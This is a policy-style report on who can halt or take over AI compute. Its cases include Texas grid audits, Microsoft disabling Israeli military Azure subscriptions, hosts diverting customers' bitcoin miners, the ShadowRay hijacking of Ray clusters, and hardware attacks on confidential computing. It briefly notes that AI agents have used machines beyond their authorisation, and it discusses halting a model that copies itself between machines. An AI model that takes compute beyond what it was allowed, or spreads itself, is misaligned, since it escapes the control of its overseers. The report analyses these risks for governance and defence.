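On 3 August 2026, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before any could move forward. He demanded details of each project's controlling owners, public subsidies, power and water use, and effects on neighbours. Any project that failed to comply would be denied a connection, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of how much power the grid could supply to a large group of projects.

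The pause did not apply to data centers outside ERCOT's territory, such as those in El Paso, or to projects that supply all their own power and never connect to the grid. It also did not automatically affect existing sites (Bavto, 2026, *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*).

Abbott was therefore using a veto over construction, whereas Senate Bill 6's forced cut is a veto over machines already running. Abilene, the Stargate site that runs OpenAI's work, illustrates the difference. Oracle told investors on 10 September that six of the site's eight buildings were complete, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, while the audit was still under way.

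A veto over building does not stop a model that a company is already running. It limits how fast the company can grow, but it can also protect it from newer rivals that don't yet have a grid connection. If the worry is that one developer has too much computing power, a general pause on construction could prolong its lead.

The pause gave the state leverage over companies that had ignored it. The PUC had earlier asked 377 data center firms about their water and power use, and only 28, or about 7%, replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). After Abbott made answering a condition of connecting to the grid, 93% of the 465 projects that ERCOT asked responded. The two requests went to different lists, but the threat of losing a connection is the obvious explanation for most of the increase. Several operators also committed to Abbott's standards within a week of the order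 (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*).

The pause's effect on the pace of construction is harder to judge. ERCOT had already planned a similar check for later in the Batch Zero process and brought it forward at Abbott's request, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. On 20 August the PUC let ERCOT proceed with a modified version of Batch Zero during the audit. ERCOT had promised the study's results by 9 April 2027, but warned in its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) that it might have to ask for more time.

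ERCOT finished collecting information on the projects' community impacts in November but did not plan to report its findings until 10 December. The PUC expected to discuss them a week later. By late November, the state had therefore not completed the audit that Abbott had made a condition of new grid approvals.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center to see what most affects its value. They estimate that opening a year late costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, and that opening three months late costs about $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, so the owner would lose less by paying twice as much for power than by waiting a year for it.

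The owner still earns most of the delayed revenue, but later, when it is worth less, and may have to pay interest in the meantime on money borrowed for construction. An AI developer could lose more than an ordinary landlord, because having fewer chips this year may leave it with a weaker model next year.

Control over when a data center connects to the grid gives a state considerable bargaining power. To stay in Batch Zero, applicants had to put up $50,000 of financial security per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100-megawatt site. A year's delay would cost such a site about 110 times that $5 million. A developer should therefore be willing to accept expensive conditions on water, noise or backup power in exchange for an earlier connection.

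The estimate is only a rough measure of the cost of Abbott's pause, because the model relies mainly on public data and its conclusions are presented as tentative. A delay also costs this much only if it postpones the data center's opening. Batch Zero was to allocate power for 2028 to 2032, so a project whose building or chips would not have been ready anyway might lose little from a few months of extra review.

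### Generating power on site

Grid delays are so expensive that developers have a strong reason to generate their own electricity. xAI installed roughly 460 megawatts of gas turbines at its Tennessee site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is nominally enough to run a data center the size of Colossus 1 without the local utility. Kern describes a power plant in Texas that Chevron is developing for Microsoft with no connection to the grid.

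A data center that can run entirely on its own gas turbines no longer depends on ERCOT or the utility, but it does depend on a gas supplier. Large quantities of gas are difficult to store on site, so a pipeline company could quickly stop the turbines by closing a valve, unless the site had another fuel or a grid connection.

Turbine makers have a weaker veto. They can delay construction by refusing to sell new machines, but turbines already on site keep running until they need parts or repairs. In the Carnegie model, doubling the cost of turbines reduces the value of a 100-megawatt site by $168 million, slightly less than a three-month delay does. A developer in a hurry should therefore be willing to pay a very high price for turbines, which gives their makers bargaining power.

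Gas turbines also need air permits, which the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues. On 21 September, Abbott told the commission to stop approving data center projects until ERCOT completed its review. A developer that had planned its own gas plant to avoid the August pause could now be waiting on Abbott for an air permit instead. The grid connection and the air permit therefore count as one decision in the earlier calculation.

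In October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that, despite the permit pause, the agency was still approving some construction permits connected with data centers. The agency said it had suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

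A data center that buys power directly from an existing plant only partly avoids the grid operator's control. Under Senate Bill 6, the PUC can require it to reduce its demand in an emergency. Utility Dive reported that in one case involving a wind farm, commissioners decided that a second large user should not stay online while the first was cut, because the aim was to make the generation available to the grid.

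The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and SpaceX appears to have received the first data center permit after that, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site. Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. She takes office on 19 January and has promised to pause data center projects again until legislators pass stricter laws. If she pauses only new approvals, SpaceX will keep its permit.

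## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200: a cloud provider cuts off a customer

A cloud provider can cut off one customer while other customers' work keeps running on neighboring machines, whereas a Texas utility that opens a breaker stops everything in the building. Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military in September 2025, after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The dispute was mostly about storage, though Microsoft also disabled some AI services. Microsoft would use the same kind of administrative software, called the control plane, to cut off a company that was training a model.

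### The recordings on Azure

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked company documents. According to the article, the unit's commander won Microsoft's support in late 2021 for a separate, customised area within the company's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

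The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought Azure services. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

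Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of anyone using its services to surveil civilians, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it sold Azure cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry.

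### How Microsoft investigated without reading the files

SecurityWeek recounts an Associated Press report that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that anyone had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) announced that finding in May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did on other companies' clouds. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the finding was partly due to the best-informed employees disclosing the least.

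Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The review relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and not on the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. Microsoft found evidence in its records that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including evidence on the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

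A cloud provider can tell from billing records how much storage a customer uses and where, but not whether the files are phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian because its outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". That phrase describes a promise not to look at customers' files. Whether Microsoft was technically able to look would depend largely on who held the encryption keys, and Microsoft has not addressed who held them in its public statements on the case.

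Microsoft therefore acted on indirect evidence. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, which relays the Guardian's account, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had broken its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted, but has not said what the ministry replied. A provider that keeps its promise not to read customers' files will often have to rely on indirect evidence, and can easily miss a real violation, as Microsoft's first review apparently did, or cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong.

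### A halt limited to named subscriptions

Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled "specified IMOD [Israel Ministry of Defense] subscriptions and their services". An Azure subscription is an administrative account that groups some of a customer's machines, storage and bills. A large customer can have many subscriptions, and Microsoft can disable one without affecting the others. Microsoft kept selling other services to the ministry and working on Israel's cybersecurity.

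This was a selective halt, applied to particular accounts rather than particular uses. If the unit had kept a second set of recordings in another army unit's subscription, Microsoft would have needed a billing clue or a tip to find it.

Critics wanted a much broader halt. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid had demanded that Microsoft cut its ties to Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians. Microsoft had fired two employees who protested in April, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. After the cut-off, the group complained in a statement reproduced by TechYes that the "vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes a joint letter with Amnesty International, Access Now and others that asked Microsoft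 to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses. EFF, the digital rights group, welcomed the decision but complained that Google and Amazon had not given substantive answers to similar questions about their own work.

Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, saw benefits and dangers in a private company being able to cut off a security agency. Courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies, so a technology company may be one of the few outsiders able to restrain a surveillance programme. But if companies often cut agencies off, the agencies may stop relying on them, especially on foreign ones. He also asked how many of its products a company would have to consider. If it objects to the surveillance itself, and not only to hosting it, it might have to worry about the same agency's use of Word or Windows.

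### The data left first

The unit seems to have moved its recordings during the fifty days between the Guardian's report and Microsoft's announcement. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian as reporting that up to 8,000 terabytes had left the Dutch data center soon after publication. Sources told the Guardian that the data might be going to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

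Berger cites Israeli news reports in which unnamed military officials claimed that the unit had expected the cut-off, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but the reported transfer makes their claim plausible. Microsoft later confirmed that its decision had led the customer to store the data with another provider.

Microsoft's veto ended the unit's use of some Azure services but probably didn't end the surveillance. Any large cloud company can store audio files, and one source told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit much less than moving to Azure. An AI developer halfway through a training run on tens of thousands of linked chips would have far more trouble finding a substitute within seven weeks.

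In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about the transfer of the data out of Microsoft's cloud, using internal screengrabs from Microsoft whistleblowers. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the ICCL alleged that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's report and that Microsoft had greatly increased the ministry's storage quotas, which limit how much data a customer can move in or out at one time.

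If all 8,000 terabytes left during the eight days before Microsoft opened its review, the transfer averaged about 93 gigabits per second, or about 93 times the speed of a fast, one-gigabit home connection. With a lower quota, the transfer would have taken longer, and some of the data might still have been in Europe when the review began.

The ICCL argued that Microsoft had helped the ministry put evidence beyond the reach of European regulators. Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that the transfer was the customer's choice and that it had not impeded the investigation. The regulator was still assessing the complaint in December.

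Whoever is right, a provider that can raise a quota can also refuse to, so it can stop a customer from moving its data out as well as cut off the customer's access. This is still veto power, since the provider gains no use of the data, but it could hurt an AI developer more than an ordinary halt. A developer that loses its machines can restart elsewhere if it has its model, but it may be unable to if the provider holds the only complete copy.

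### Microsoft in 2026

In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left the company. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with it about the ministry's use of Microsoft systems. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. According to IHRB, Microsoft was alarmed that storing the data in Europe exposed it to European Union law.

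If Globes is right, the company did not act as a single decision-maker. Microsoft's local staff may have known things that headquarters did not, and other employees leaked documents that eventually forced headquarters to act.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in early June, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the September findings unchanged and confirmed that the company still supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts and described a new channel for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* objected that nobody had ever examined what the military data contained. The protests continued. A Microsoft technician in Italy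 resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to join a workers' "intifada", according to ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026).

### What else a control plane can do

The allegations against Microsoft concern data that it stored and helped to move, not any use of the data for its own purposes. But a control plane can do much more than disable an account.

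A cloud provider can reassign machines within minutes by shutting down one customer's virtual machines (software computers that share physical hardware) and starting somebody else's on the same chips. It can also copy disks. Cloud platforms routinely back up disks by taking snapshots, and an administrator can attach an unencrypted snapshot to another machine and read it. If the disk holds an AI developer's model weights, the snapshot is a copy of the model. The provider can also reset access. Platforms let administrators replace a lost password or login key, and the same function could lock a customer out of its own machines and let in somebody else, who could then redirect a running model.

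Contracts normally forbid a provider to do any of this for its own benefit, but if the provider does it anyway, the customer can only claim damages afterwards. Internal access controls stop most individual employees. An engineer may need to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a permission that expires within hours. These controls do little if the company's management decides to break them. Audit logs make secret misuse riskier by recording who did what, but the provider usually keeps the logs itself, and outside auditors check only a sample.

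Encryption, by contrast, can make the copied data useless, because the provider can't read it if only the customer holds the keys. Many customers keep their keys in the provider's own key service for convenience, which gives much weaker protection against the provider. Even a customer that guards its keys well needs confidential computing to protect a model while it runs, and researchers with physical access to the hardware have found ways to attack confidential computing.

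The law can punish a provider that takes a customer's data without permission. Copying a rival's weights would probably break trade secret law in most countries where large clouds operate. European data protection law, which covers personal data such as phone calls, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Microsoft's maximum fine would be about $11.3 billion, based on its revenue of $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year.

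The law can also force a provider to act against its customer, and the provider's home government may be able to compel this wherever the machines are. Before the Azure project grew, according to +972 Magazine, Israeli officials raised the possibility that lawsuits abroad could compel a cloud company to hand over stored data, and a 2022 Justice Ministry opinion warned that foreign human rights laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway, and Microsoft halted part of its service without any known court order.

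### Cloud providers as regulators' intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and the developers of the most capable AI systems, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. They gave providers four roles: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. They divided two of these roles further because some tasks require the provider to see what the customer is running.

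| Role | Task | What the provider needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect buildings, hardware and networks against theft and sabotage | Its own premises and systems |
| Record-keeper | Keep records of customers and their computing use | Billing and usage data |
| Verifier | Check who a customer is, whether it is training a large model and how much computing it uses | Identity documents and patterns of use |
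| Verifier | Check which data or model a customer is using | The customer's code or data |
| Enforcer | Cut off a customer's account | Nothing inside the workload |
| Enforcer | Cut off one particular model | The customer's code or data |

Only the enforcer's role requires veto power. A provider needs no other power to cut off an account, and Heim and colleagues judged this highly feasible because providers already do it. Microsoft used this power on the ministry, based on the sort of information a record-keeper has. It did not do the more detailed kind of verification, which would have required opening the files.

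Providers can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening its data. A large training run uses thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such technical data to tell apart AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. At that error rate, a provider screening 1,000 jobs would mislabel about 50. Heim and colleagues warn that a real cloud is more varied than these test conditions, and that a wrong report to a regulator could have serious consequences. A customer could also disguise its work, which would slow it somewhat, or split it among several providers.

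Stopping a single model is much harder. Suppose one of a developer's models starts copying itself from machine to machine, and a regulator wants to stop that model but keep the developer's other services running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered such a selective halt impossible unless the provider looked directly at the customer's code or data. A provider with that much access might also be able to copy the model. So a government that asked for more precise halts could give cloud companies more power to commandeer, even if it only wanted a better veto.

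Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further development, confidential computing could let a customer prove a particular fact about its workload, such as which model it is running, while keeping the rest hidden. The provider could then halt the right model without being able to read it.

The American scheme in the paper builds on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the technical argument does not depend on that order.

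### When the provider also trains models

A cloud provider that owns its hardware has everything it needs to take over a customer's model except, in some cases, the decryption keys. It therefore comes closer than any other ordinary commercial party to holding both veto power and commandeering power over its customers' AI work.

A provider gains more from this position if it also trains its own models. It has a use for the chips, like SpaceX at Colossus 1, and its researchers could learn from a rival's weights. A company that only rents out machines would have little use for a stolen model that it could not openly sell. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop models and rent machines to other AI developers.

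Heim and colleagues recognise the overlap and argue that rules should cover a provider's internal computing as well as its customers'. But a provider that enforces the rules would then have to cut off its own laboratory, so someone outside the company would need a way to make it do so. With a rival's laboratory, the danger is that the provider would interpret the rules too harshly, because it would benefit from doing so.

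Microsoft had no commercial interest in cutting off Unit 8200. In 2023 it had estimated internally that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so enforcing its terms probably cost it money. If Microsoft cut off a competing AI developer for breaking the same terms, it would be much harder to tell whether the violation was the real reason.

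## Taking over other people's machines: mining hosts, hijacked clusters and attacks on secure hardware

Microsoft runs Azure's control plane, so it could have done far more to its customer than cut it off. A landlord that supplies only a building, electricity and an internet connection presumably has no such power over the machines inside. Bitcoin mining is a useful test of that assumption, because many mining companies keep their machines in other companies' buildings, and several have faced their hosts in court.

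A bitcoin mining machine is a specialised computer that makes trillions of guesses a second at a mathematical puzzle, for a chance of earning new bitcoin. It can't run an AI model, but the roles in bitcoin mining are divided much as they are at an AI data center, and some of the companies are the same. Core Scientific, for example, hosted bitcoin machines before it hosted AI chips.

### Core Scientific switches off a customer

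Core Scientific was hosting more than 37,000 mining machines for Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that filed for bankruptcy in July 2022. Core accused Celsius of refusing to pay its bills after the filing. Celsius replied that Core had installed machines late and supplied less power than the contract required, and it asked the court to hold Core in contempt, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of *WSJ Pro Bankruptcy*'s reporting.

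Core could physically have cut the power at any time. It went to court first, presumably because American law generally stops creditors from acting against a bankrupt company without the court's permission. Meanwhile, it lost money every day on the machines, and in December it filed for bankruptcy too, partly because Celsius hadn't paid.

The two bankrupt companies then agreed that Core would switch off the machines. The Block's *Core Scientific will cut power to 37,000 Celsius miners* (2023) put Celsius's debt for power through November at $7.8 million, or about $210 per machine. Core told the court it would cut the power on 3 January 2023 and that the machines would go back to Celsius at Celsius's expense before 18 March, according to Blockworks' *Core Scientific To Switch Off Celsius’ Miners, Freeing Space for Other Clients*.

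Core got back floor space and electricity that it could sell to somebody else, and Celsius kept its machines. Core had only halted the machines, and slowly, since the dispute had been running since October. A bankrupt AI developer might likewise keep its compute for some months while owing its host money.

### Mawson and the diverted machines

On 6 March 2025 Consensus Colocation and Stone Ridge Ventures sued another host, Mawson Hosting, in Delaware. Their *Verified Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2025) alleges that Mawson locked them out of 21,756 mining machines in Midland, Pennsylvania, and then mined bitcoin with them for itself. Stone Ridge Ventures owned the machines, which the complaint values at more than $30 million, and Consensus ran them. TheEnergyMag's *NYDIG’s Parent Firm Stone Ridge Accuses Mawson of $30M Bitcoin Miner Theft* (2025) reports that both companies belong to the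 group behind NYDIG, a bitcoin financial firm.

According to the plaintiffs, the trouble began when Consensus gave notice in January that it was leaving. The two sides agreed that its last day would be 31 March and that it could start removing machines on 3 March. They then disagreed over two invoices totaling $1,978,000. On 21 February Mawson deactivated the keycards of Consensus's staff, but it let them back in three days later.

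At about seven in the morning on 28 February, Mawson allegedly cut off Consensus's remote connection, barred its staff from the site again and changed the machines' settings so that the proceeds went to accounts Mawson chose. Consensus paid the disputed invoices in full later that day, but Mawson asked for a further $17,505.45 in late fees and still kept it out. The plaintiffs put the machines' revenue at $100,000 to $200,000 a day. Even at the lower figure, the machines would have earned the late fees in a little over four hours, before electricity costs.

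In its defence, Mawson relied on a contract amendment that Consensus had agreed to in December 2023, when Mawson was short of cash. The amendment let Mawson "reconfigure, point and/or redirect some or all" of the machines if Consensus fell behind on its deposit and other payments. Mawson had to put the earnings, after costs, towards the deposit and report them to Consensus every week. The plaintiffs argued that the right to redirect the machines had expired on 1 April 2024 and that the deposit was fully paid in any case.

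Whoever was right about the dates, the two companies had written commandeering power into an ordinary hosting contract as security for a debt. A cloud company worried about not being paid could ask an AI developer for a similar term.

On 13 March, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn issued a temporary order that barred Mawson from using the machines or blocking access to them, according to Law360's *Host Co. Can’t Force Bitcoin Miner From Pa. Property, For Now* (2025). The host's parent company, Mawson Infrastructure Group, said instead in its report for the third quarter of 2025 that the parties agreed at the hearing to end the redirection, while the contract stayed in force and the machines stayed in place until at least 20 March. Both accounts can be true, because judges often turn an agreement between the parties into an order. All the machines had left by 15 April.

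An order of this kind preserves the status quo until a fuller hearing, and it is not a finding that Mawson broke the law. Consensus and its affiliate sought damages in arbitration, and Mawson has denied their claims. But Mawson's own report refers to "Mawson's redirection of its miners", so the dispute seems to have been about whether Mawson was entitled to redirect the machines, not whether it did.

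By the plaintiffs' estimate of daily revenue, 13 days of diversion would be worth $1.3 million to $2.6 million. In July 2025 a New York court allowed them to freeze $1.3 million of Mawson Hosting's assets in the state, but Mawson reported that it had none there. The arbitrator was due to hear the case in late April 2026. Reuters' *Mawson Infrastructure Group Settles Legal Disputes, Reduces Potential Liability* reported that in February 2026 Mawson reached a confidential settlement with a hosting customer without admitting liability. The brief did not name the customer, which may well have been Consensus.

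The law deters a company in Mawson's position less than it deters Microsoft. The plaintiffs believed that Mawson and its affiliates had a combined market value of about $10 million, a third of what the machines were worth, and doubted that Mawson could pay a large award. A lawsuit that takes a year is also less of a threat to a host that may be insolvent in a few months.

Other customers have made similar accusations. In March 2024 Block Mining sued a host in central Washington called Hosting Source. McDermott, the law firm that represented Block Mining, alleges that the host shut off Block Mining's remote monitoring, diverted its bitcoin and refused to hand over the machines. A team that Block Mining sent to the site found the building locked.

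### Why mining machines are easier to take over than an AI cluster

A mining machine does one job, and its settings specify which account is paid for it. Anyone who can administer the machine can change that account. The new controller doesn't need decryption keys, because the machine holds no valuable secrets. Nor do they need to find customers, because companies that pool miners' output buy it at the market rate. Consensus sold its output to one such company.

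Mawson already had possession of the machines and could control them through the building's own network. It needed few staff beyond those already looking after the site.

A host that seized an AI cluster would have more work to do than one that seized mining machines. If the tenant had encrypted its disks and kept the keys, the host would get the chips but no usable model. It would have to install its own software, get thousands of chips working together again, and find either a model of its own to run or customers who would rent the machines without asking where they came from. This would give the tenant time to go to court. Consensus sued within a week of losing its machines and had a court order a week after that.

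These obstacles are much smaller for a host that already runs AI clusters, as SpaceX does at Colossus 1. Mining hosts are also moving into AI computing. Mawson Infrastructure Group announced a GPU pilot programme in October 2025, while the arbitration was under way, and said it hoped to become an AI cloud or infrastructure provider.

The dispute also shows that a landlord can sometimes redirect machines it doesn't own. Mawson provided space, power and a network, and the network was enough to redirect the machines. A tenant that installs its own AI chips in somebody else's building should therefore care who runs the network there and whether that party can reach the machines' administrative controls.

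### AI clusters hijacked from outside

Attackers have taken over AI machines without owning the chips, the building or the network. The best-documented example is ShadowRay, a series of attacks on clusters that use Ray, a free program for spreading AI work over many machines. The security company Oligo revealed the first attacks in March 2024. They had begun in September 2023, according to OffSeq's news summary, *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*. The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and other secrets, and took data from running AI jobs.

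In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a second campaign, run by different attackers, that Oligo found in early November 2025. They think it may have started in September 2024, about 14 months before anyone exposed it.

The number of hijacked machines is uncertain. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone could reach over the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. The attackers had broken into only some of these servers, and others were decoys that security researchers use to attract intruders. Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, the exposed servers included machines at working startups and research labs.

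The intruders mostly mined cryptocurrency, though they also stole data. They looked for clusters with Nvidia A100s, older AI chips that cost $3 to $4 an hour each to rent. At those prices, renting 100 of them for a 30-day month would cost $216,000 to $288,000. The intruders probably earned far less than that from mining, but they weren't paying for the chips or the electricity. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and shut down each other's mining programs, and sometimes the owner's work as well.

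Oligo found the campaign after its researchers noticed that some of its customers were running Ray and decided to look at Ray's security again. The attackers had not targeted those customers. On at least one hijacked cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a mining program was using them, so an owner who checked it would have seen nothing wrong.

Stopping the attackers was harder than finding them. They distributed their software through an account on GitLab, a code-sharing site, until GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November they were using a rival site, GitHub. They lost their collection of files there on 17 November and set up another the same day.

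Ray's developers have never directly fixed the weakness that both campaigns used, because they don't regard it as a flaw. They designed Ray for closed, trusted networks and tell users to keep it off the open internet. Many users don't follow that advice. The owners of these clusters had, in effect, unknowingly given commandeering power over their machines to anyone who found them.

AI agents have also used machines beyond their authorisation, so the intruder need not be a person.

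ShadowRay is strong evidence that more than a few parties can commandeer AI compute, but much weaker evidence that outsiders could commandeer enough to affect the balance of power between AI developers. Mining suits hijacked machines because it splits into small, independent pieces, so losing one machine doesn't hold up the rest. Training a leading model can't be split up that way, so a few hundred clusters on different continents would be of little use for it, especially as each might be lost when its owner notices the extra electricity use.

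Copying something is an easier task for an intruder, because a single badly protected cluster may hold a valuable model or the password to a larger system. The most capable models are presumably on better-protected machines, but security against intruders does not necessarily protect those models from the companies that operate the machines.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to hide an AI developer's running model from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using keys that never leave the chip. It also produces an attestation, a signed proof of what hardware and software the machine is running. The developer sends the machine the keys to the model only after checking this proof. The protection depends on the operator being unable to read the memory or forge the signature.

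In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that did one or the other with cheap equipment. A team from KU Leuven and British universities developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then worked with a company called Synkhronix on TEE.fail, which appeared in late October. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area that confidential computing creates.) All three attacks used a device placed between the processor and its memory.

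| Attack | Equipment cost | Protections affected | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | Read and changed protected data on Intel machines; passed off a tampered system as genuine on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Extracted the secret key that signs a machine's attestations |
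| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and other signing keys from AMD ones |

TEE.fail matters most for AI, because many servers built around Nvidia's H100 use main processors of the generation it affects. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode works together with a protected system on the server's main processor, and the customer needs proof that both are genuine. With a stolen signing key, the researchers could forge the main processor's half of that proof without breaking into the GPU. A developer that relied on the forged proof could send its model to an unprotected machine, whose operator could save a copy.

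None of the three teams copied a commercial model from a working data center. They tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't automatically apply to systems such as the GB200, in which Nvidia supplies the main processor as well as the GPU. The attacker needs both physical access and administrative control of the server. A burglar or a landlord with a key would have only physical access. The company that operates the machines usually has both, and so might a government that seized the building and ordered the staff to cooperate.

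Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks like these are outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to withstand. Nvidia excludes them as well, and AMD said it did not plan to issue a fix. This position is defensible. An attacker has to open a server and install a device in it, which is much harder to do unnoticed in a well-run data center than in a laboratory. Confidential computing also still protects customers from a dishonest administrator who works remotely and from other customers on the same machine.

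Customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust the operator, who is best placed to open a server. If the protection holds only while the operator keeps its own staff away from the hardware, customers still have to trust the operator.

A full repair would be difficult for machines already in use, because the weakness comes from the way their processors encrypt memory. The same data stored in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can compare results. Intel's first version of SGX had stronger safeguards but covered only a small amount of memory. Intel gave up some of those safeguards so that SGX could protect a server's much larger memory without slowing it down too much. Software updates can make particular attacks harder, and Intel can revoke a signing key once it learns the key has been extracted, but proofs forged with that key look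 genuine until then.

As long as a developer relies on machines with this weakness, whoever controls the building may be able to copy the models inside. An operator that seemed able only to halt a tenant's work or repossess its chips could also take the tenant's most valuable asset. The remaining defences are older ones: locked cages, cameras, the tenant's own guards, or keeping the best models out of buildings that a rival runs.

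### What the owner notices

Celsius knew which day its machines would stop. Consensus objected to the diversion on the day it began, but Mawson had done little to hide it, since it had cut off the customer's remote connection and locked out the customer's staff.

A more careful host could have stolen the output of fewer machines over a longer period. If it had left the customer's remote connection alone and diverted 2% of the machines, or about 435, it would have taken $2,000 to $4,000 a day at the plaintiffs' estimate of revenue. Some machines are always out of order in a building with more than 20,000, so the customer might have blamed the missing output on faults for weeks. The owners of the clusters hijacked in the second ShadowRay campaign may have gone more than a year without noticing that someone else was using their machines.

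A copy is even harder to detect, because the original keeps working and no output goes missing. The equipment used in WireTap and TEE.fail only observes traffic to and from memory, so the server's software may record nothing unusual. The developer might learn of the theft only when a suspiciously similar model appeared elsewhere or an employee of the operator revealed it.

A tenant also can't ask a court to stop an abuse it doesn't know about. Consensus got its machines back in about six weeks because it could tell a judge exactly when it had lost them. If somebody copied a developer's model, the developer would have no such date, and by the time it had proof, the court could do little about the copy.

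This also makes the public record undercount copying. If outsiders learn of every halt but only one copy in ten, and they know of 20 halts and two copies, the true number of copies is probably closer to 20. The scarcity of known cases of hosts copying tenants' models is therefore only weak evidence that hosts don't do it.

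## Data centers in the Gulf: host states, exporters, cable owners and attackers

American AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are exposed to governments and armies, which may not have to answer to a court as a mining host does when it locks out its customer. The host state controls the electricity and the police, the US government decides which chips the sites may receive, and the sites are within range of Iranian drones.

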